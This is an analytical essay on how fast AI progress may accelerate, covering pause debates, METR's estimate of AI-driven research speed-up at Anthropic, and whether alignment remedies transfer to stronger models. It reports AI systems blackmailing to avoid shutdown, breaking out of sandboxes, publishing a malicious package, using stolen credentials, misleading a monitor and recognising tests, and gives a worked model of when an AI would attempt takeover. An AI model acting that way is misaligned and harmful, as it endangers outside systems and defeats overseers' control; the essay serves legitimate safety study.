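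Opinions about pausing depend on more than overhangs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle. Lifland and Leicht disagree about stopping, but neither wants companies to resume at full speed immediately after a pause.

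### Chip limits on China as a partial test

Nobody has paused AI development worldwide, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have therefore continued their research with much less computing power than they wanted. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, computing power takes about a year and a half to grow ninefold.

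The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading models. A shortage of chips has evidently not stopped Chinese progress, and a worldwide limit on computing power would probably not stop AI progress either. The comparison is rough, though, because we can't tell from a country's total computing power how much its best company uses for one model.

Chinese developers can also learn from American ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. In a worldwide pause, developers would have no leader to copy, so progress on limited hardware might be slower than China's has been.

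We can't yet tell from the restrictions what happens when a pause ends, because Chinese developers have not suddenly gained a large amount of computing power. If they did, and their models went from months behind to months ahead within one or two training runs, that would be good evidence that they had accumulated better methods they lacked the chips to use. If the gap closed slowly, Heninger's view would look stronger. Either result would be hard to see because the US government has tightened and loosened the rules piecemeal. Even a clear result would test only part of the argument, because during a ban on training, chips would accumulate as well as methods.

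The restrictions have also led China to put more money into making its own chips, because it can't rely on buying American ones. A pause in the United States alone might similarly increase investment in AI development abroad. The world's frontier would then keep moving, and by the end of the pause others would already have built some of the systems that American companies had been forbidden to build.

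## Whether AI-run research turns smooth progress into a very fast rise

Christiano expected AI progress to follow a smooth curve, and Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap to overwhelming power. Both could turn out largely right if AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Capability would rise continuously but faster and faster, until progress that once took a year took days, and the lack of a jump would make little difference to the people living through it.

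Time horizons show how quickly this could happen. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the next doubling also takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. The first six doublings would bring the horizon to about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work.

| Time saved on each successive doubling | Doublings 1 to 6 | Doublings 7 to 12 | Doublings 13 to 18 |
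|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 months | 22 months | 22 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 3.5 months | 4 weeks |
| 30% | 11 months | 5 weeks | under 5 days |

If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, observers would see only a moderate speed-up for most of the first year. Soon afterwards, a company that released a model every two months could have a more than 64-fold increase between one release and the next. No real process could follow the lower rows forever, because they require infinitely many doublings in a finite time (12 months in the bottom row). Something would have to slow the rise, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people.

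### A loop in three stages

Whether progress steepens like this depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026) divides into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. First, more capable AI does more research work. Second, the extra labour increases total research effort, though researchers also need computing power for experiments. Third, the extra effort produces more capable AI, though each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress even if computing power stays fixed.

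A simple model shows what "strong enough" means. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, $L$ research labour, $K$ computing power for experiments and $E$ total research effort:

$$L = A^{\lambda}, \qquad E = L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{growth rate of } A = \frac{E}{A^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly better software increases labour, $\alpha$ is how much labour matters relative to computing power, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $K$ stays at 1, the growth rate is $A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if $\alpha\lambda$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, progress speeds up only if doubling the quality of the software more than quadruples the labour.

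This model has a critical point, as Yudkowsky argued, but capability doesn't jump when the loop crosses it. If $\alpha\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.1, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and if it exceeds $\beta$ by 0.5, each takes 29% less. A loop just past the critical point therefore speeds up slowly at first.

Davidson distinguishes the claim that AI will soon be able to do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating into an intelligence explosion. The first could be true without the second, though people often conflate them. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

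### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best public evidence about the loop comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

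METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

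The result depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and notes that recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which would mean progress both jumped and sped up.

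METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff disagreed about some of it.

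AI was not yet running the research by itself. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon do so.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI doing the research rather than more computing power or another input. In November, Anthropic wrote in a document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet"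 the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speedup could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

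METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was close enough to the threshold that whether it had crossed depended on how it did the calculation, and nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

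### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic may have made the gains from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration on the ECI was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until about a year later, by a similar factor of roughly two. The frontier's pace has not doubled twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before.

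This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend changed, so the delay would have to be in expanding that kind of training, which outsiders can't see. METR's staff saw internal evidence and still thought AI was the main cause of the current pace.

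If Anthropic's progress sped up because reasoning training arrived late, it should continue through 2027 along a straight line at the new, steeper slope. If the loop is driving progress and is strong enough, the slope should keep rising. A year of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the rise in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the uncertainty.

Davidson argues that some evidence for a strong loop remains even if AI increased research labour by less than METR thinks. Each unit of research effort must then have produced more progress than he had expected, which makes the last stage of the loop stronger. That inference is weaker if the gain came from reasoning training, because a company can introduce a particular method only once.

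### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra estimates how much more.

She begins with the two parts of effective compute. Researchers improve the algorithms, while training compute goes on growing at its usual rate. If algorithms normally supply a share $s$ of progress, they must improve $m$ times as fast for overall progress to double:

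$$sm + (1-s) = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

Cotra puts $m$ at 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to $s$ between two-thirds and a half. She then widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so if computing power stays the same, research output grows with the square root of labour. On that assumption, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

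Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Companies used to offset this by steadily hiring people and buying chips. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute increasingly more just to keep progress at double speed. She guesses that after several months of this, AI must be multiplying labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

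Tenfold labour in this sense is worth much more than ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives ten days for each day outside. This is a large claim, because AI would have to speed up thinking, meetings and decisions as well as programming.

Ryan Greenblatt used a similar model in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He assumed that algorithms supply two-thirds of progress and that research output grows with labour to the power of 0.55:

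$$\text{pace of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Speeding up labour fourfold would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times. With powers of 0.3 and 0.7, which he also considered somewhat plausible, doubling the pace would take speed-ups of about 21 and 3.7 times respectively. He estimated that it would take about eight times under the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Anthropic had implied about 40 times, which he thought much too high.

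The table applies Greenblatt's formula to METR's range of results. Except in the first row, it assumes that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace (earlier rate = 1) | Share of the speed-up due to AI | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (a doubling due entirely to AI) | 100% | 5.3 |
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 80% | 1.2 |
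| 1.4 (other developers included) | 80% | 2.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 80% | 3.8 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 80% | 8.7 |

Cotra's allowance would raise all of these, but her tenfold figure is still near the top of what METR's public results support. The main estimate is closer to fourfold or fivefold.

### How productive are the researchers?

Measuring productivity directly would avoid this chain of assumptions, but the measurements are poor. In April Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about fourfold for its staff from using Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt complained that the figure's meaning was unclear. It could mean that AI was as useful as making everyone work four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many people. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken staff four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim, because some of that work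 was worth doing only because AI made it quick.

Greenblatt's own guess for the first meaning was about 1.55. By his formula, that makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. This fits the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected for 2026. Greenblatt wrote that if the fourfold figure were real, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. METR's later results suggest that his guess of 1.55 was too low, or that AI's help grew very quickly over the summer.

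Surveys can also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In May, METR (2026) published its own survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR had reasons to suspect that these estimates were too high. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them slower.

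Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer productivity from the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that AI coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher achieves. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, the gain is

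$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

The eightfold increase would have been impossible if researchers could use code only in fixed proportion to their other work. If coding became instant, people who had spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, so they would need only twice as much code.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful code, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person would for the same function, Kwa's figure falls from 2.8 to 2.1. Some of the code may also have little value. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

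By Greenblatt's formula, a labour gain of 2.1 to 2.8 would make progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Coding help could therefore account for the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers, but not for a doubling. A doubling would mean that AI has become much more useful since the spring or is also speeding up other parts of research.

### What could slow the loop

The first possible bottleneck is computing power. AI can supply more labour within weeks, but new chip plants and data centres take years, so researchers could end up with far more ideas than they can test. How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Suppose that labour $L$ rises while computing power stays at 1, and that

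$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-r} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/r}.$$

Research effort then can't exceed $2^{1/r}$, however large $L$ becomes. As $r$ approaches zero, the ceiling disappears and effort grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes.

| Research labour | Effort with no ceiling | Effort with a ceiling of 16 | Effort with a ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
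| 100 times | 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

Davidson thinks METR's results rule out a severe bottleneck, since progress has roughly doubled without computing power growing any faster. This counts against the last column of the table, because doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve at least 2.5 times as fast. But it doesn't distinguish between the other two columns, which differ by less than a fifth at ten times the labour and almost fourfold at a thousand times. Davidson finds a bottleneck that begins to matter later the most plausible kind, so he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

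Some algorithms may also be useful only in very large training runs. Researchers could not discover or benefit from these much faster than the runs grow, however much labour AI supplied. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) gives this idea some support, describing new algorithms as discoveries made on the way to larger scale and saying that progress on them tends to go with access to computing power. As evidence against the idea, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well.

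Research also includes work that no program can score, such as choosing a question or deciding that a surprising result is a mistake. If AI doesn't speed up tasks that used to take a share $q$ of researchers' time, it can't make research more than $1/q$ times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI must therefore speed up tasks that used to take at least 90% of their time.

OpenAI's internal data suggest that AI does not yet run research there on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. Naam finds that, for the same models, benchmark estimates of the task length they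 can complete with 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

But this bottleneck is easing. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A person who steps in for ten minutes during an eight-hour task hardly slows it down. Planning and judgement look like the more lasting obstacle, because it's hard to train AI on them when it may take months to learn whether a decision was right.

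### Expecting further jumps

Pachocki expects AI systems in the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and to do more and more of their own development. He is comparing these jumps with the progress made in the three years since mid-2023, when OpenAI got its first promising results with reasoning training. By "jumps" he therefore means large gains over a few years, which could all lie on a continuous curve. He bases the forecast on internal results that he doesn't describe.

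Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson is more cautious. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards.

### Does competition drive the loop?

Christiano feared a very fast takeoff if people went from not using AI to speed up AI research to suddenly doing so. Competition has made this unlikely, because rival companies gave their programmers AI assistants while the assistants were still weak and have replaced them with better ones every few months. AI's contribution to AI research has therefore grown gradually, leaving no unused research labour that someone could deploy all at once.

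But the same rivalry makes the later rise steeper. In the investment model, competition keeps firms' capability on a straight line whose slope depends partly on how quickly costs fall. Once AI does research, costs fall faster as capability grows, so the line curves upwards and competition keeps firms accelerating along it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he also writes that greatly accelerating such research is not necessarily the right choice for the research community as a whole.

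Competition slows the loop in some ways. It divides the world's chips among companies that repeat one another's experiments, and each has to use many of its chips to serve customers. Secrecy slows the spread of ideas, as Anthropic evidently intended when it redacted METR's report. But each company can still use its best model to develop the next one. A shortage of chips may even strengthen the incentive to do so, since a company that can't buy more computing power has to find better algorithms to get ahead.

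A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a rival. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he expects doubts about how well companies can monitor their models to increasingly hold back progress. But a company under pressure from its rivals could ignore such doubts, which it couldn't do with a shortage of chips or ideas.

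## Whether smooth progress gives time to test alignment on weaker systems

OpenAI's approach to safety depends heavily on AI progress being continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first AGI to be one in a long series of increasingly useful systems.

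If AGI came all at once, developers could prepare for it only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. This is OpenAI's reason for "iterative deployment", in which it releases a series of gradually stronger systems, studies how they fail and how people misuse them, and applies the lessons to later systems.

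Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes the history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and that many safety experts welcomed the caution given what people knew then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but writes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it works only if developers also use it to decide when to stop. He thinks a company can be bolder with a model it controls than with one anyone can download, because control gives it better options if something goes wrong.

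OpenAI's argument holds only if failures appear in weaker systems before they become catastrophic in stronger ones, developers have enough time to find remedies, and those remedies still work on the stronger systems.

### Do failures appear first in weaker systems?

In 2025, researchers showed that leading models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

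The most detailed account of a real failure is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

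Anthropic attributes the four incidents to two faults. The models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both. Mythos Preview, for example, had searched for users' credentials where it should not have looked. The models in the four incidents hid nothing and pursued no goals beyond the exercise. The incidents fit OpenAI's argument because known faults became more serious in models that were still far from able to cause a catastrophe.

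But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the fault was. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fourfold in seven months. A failure can therefore occur first in a weaker system and go unnoticed until its developer has built a much stronger one.

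Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins, but the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

Failures may also become harder to see. Researchers learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them.

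The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by one researcher. The response argues that being able to predict a situation doesn't make it safe. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. Such a change could be continuous and still happen too fast for anyone to manage.

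Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the decisive failure can't appear in a weaker system, because it requires an AI that can overpower humanity. Developers do all their testing before that point, but their methods have to work after it, and if the methods fail, the developers won't survive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. Unlike a probe, an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would have a reason to behave well until it could win.

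A simple calculation shows how smoothly improving ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI would gain $G$ from a successful takeover and lose $L$ from a failed one. It makes an attempt only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose an AI would lose nine times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, so it waits until its chance of success exceeds 90%. If a takeover takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 61% chance of success and does nothing. At 99.8% per step, its chance is just over 90% and it acts, though its testers would have seen only a slight improvement in reliability.

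Alexander's patient AI judges its own chances accurately, but real models often don't. Mythos 5, for example, misread or ignored plain evidence about where it was. Weaker models with the same hidden goals should therefore sometimes act too early and reveal those goals. But a developer might train away these clumsy attempts without changing the goal behind them.

The lack of failed takeover attempts is some evidence that today's models have no goal of taking over, but much weaker evidence about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

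### Do remedies still work on stronger systems?

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI turned this question into an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. As a stand-in, Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a large one. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the large model trained on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had recovered:

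$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{strong, weak labels}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong, correct labels}} - P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $P$ is a model's score. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if the teacher had made no mistakes. With a teacher at about GPT-2's level and the best training method, GPT-4 reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The results were much worse on the kind of data companies use to train chatbots.

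Later work has tried to close the rest of the gap. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and others, 2025) removed the teacher and trained models on their own labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave the original problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chatbot data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

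The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. In these experiments the teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion. One of the better methods did very well on these small models, but when Wen and colleagues first tried it on a large one, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, they found no measurable improvement. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of the model's existing knowledge.

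*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results with models closer in size. The researchers asked AI agents to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), in open models with about two to seven billion parameters. On the tests whose scores the agents were trying to raise, their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

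The computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so a model 4.7 times as large, trained on the same amount of text, represents about one year of growth. OpenAI's argument relies on steps of roughly this kind, though the largest model in these transfer tests had only 14 billion parameters. In an early trial on a commercial model, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until its scores on the ten failures came close to the released version's, but researchers already knew how to measure all ten.

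#### From one situation to another

A remedy must also work in situations that its designers didn't foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after different kinds of training.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
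|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on conversations in which an AI gives advice needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as training on the larger set of near-copies of the dilemmas, although the AI giving the advice faced no temptation itself. It also produced the best-behaved model in a broader audit. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations, and it can make matters worse by hiding the symptom that would have alerted researchers to the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it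 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a similar experiment on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers gave one copy 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and another copy the same number about AIs choosing badly. The copies differed on questions close to those documents, but they behaved about equally well in realistic conversations and agent tasks. In one test, the copy given the documents about AIs choosing badly behaved better.

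The two results are compatible, because the documents differed and OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The results together suggest that success depends on details that nobody yet understands well enough to predict. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

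#### From one model to the next

Alignment has been much less smooth than capability across recent Claude models. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran several models through them. The first test had no solution within the rules, and a model could complete the second only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
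|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Nobody would have predicted 82% for Mythos 5 from the results of the two Opus 4 models. The exact figures are uncertain because the software running the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. But the rise and fall are too large to dismiss. Even a correct forecast of Mythos 5's time horizon would have been little help in predicting how it would behave.

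The newer models also did better on a separate test of biased reasoning, which Anthropic scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the two newer models, and it suspects that better practice tasks and more alignment training lowered their scores.

Developers can evidently reduce a failure without aiming at it directly. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 belong to the same generation as Mythos 5, while OpenAI's argument depends on remedies from weaker models preventing failures in stronger ones. Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing that. The company had early versions of deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It went back to a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and continued with a wider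 set of alignment tasks. On the same scale, biased reasoning fell from an average of 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 in the released model. A remedy that was partly ready beforehand would probably have helped.

#### The sharp left turn

Soares expects alignment techniques that have worked for years to stop working when AI becomes generally capable, which *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) calls the "sharp left turn". An AI that learns to think well will improve in many fields together, because the same methods of reasoning work in all of them and because its mistakes cause failures it can learn from. If it misunderstands physics, for example, its machines won't work. Its goals aren't corrected in this way, since an AI can pursue a slightly wrong goal just as effectively as the right one. Soares therefore expects the AI's ability to extend much further than its alignment, and its earlier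 good behaviour to prove shallow.

His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception. If the human leap came from learning to accumulate culture, which AI has done from the start, the precedent gives little reason to expect AI's abilities to leap. But the claim about goals doesn't depend on a leap, and if it is right, alignment would still fail under continuous progress, over months instead of days.

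Experiments on current models offer some evidence that good behaviour isn't always shallow. Training Claude on a few million tokens of ethical advice changed how it acted in quite different situations. Bad behaviour can spread too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 practice tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and gave advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. Training on narrow tasks can evidently change something like a model's general character, for better or worse. But all this evidence comes from models whose behaviour people can still check.

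*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, says that even optimists typically expect monitoring and similar methods to fail once AI can do harm that people would not recognise even if someone pointed it out. These methods may all fail at about the same time, because they depend on the same human judgement, and this could happen before AI is broadly superhuman.

OpenAI hopes to reduce such risks by stacking several safeguards, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. How much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are $n$ safeguards, each of which fails with probability $f$, and a probability $c$ that something defeats them all together. The chance that nothing stops the failure is

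$$c + (1-c)f^n.$$

Five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 100,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that a common cause makes all five fail, the chance of total failure is about 5%, and adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly lowers it.

In a small example of a common cause, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while taking harmful actions, and these statements also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When Anthropic later ran the transcript through that monitor, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about half when the model's written reasoning was removed. Other safeguards Anthropic uses would have blocked the attack, so not all the layers shared this weakness.

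### Is there enough time?

The best public models now have time horizons of nearly 30 hours. Suppose that developers want to test their methods at about that level before anyone builds a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours, which is about six months of full-time work. The number of doublings between the two is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1000}{30}\right) \approx 5.1.$$

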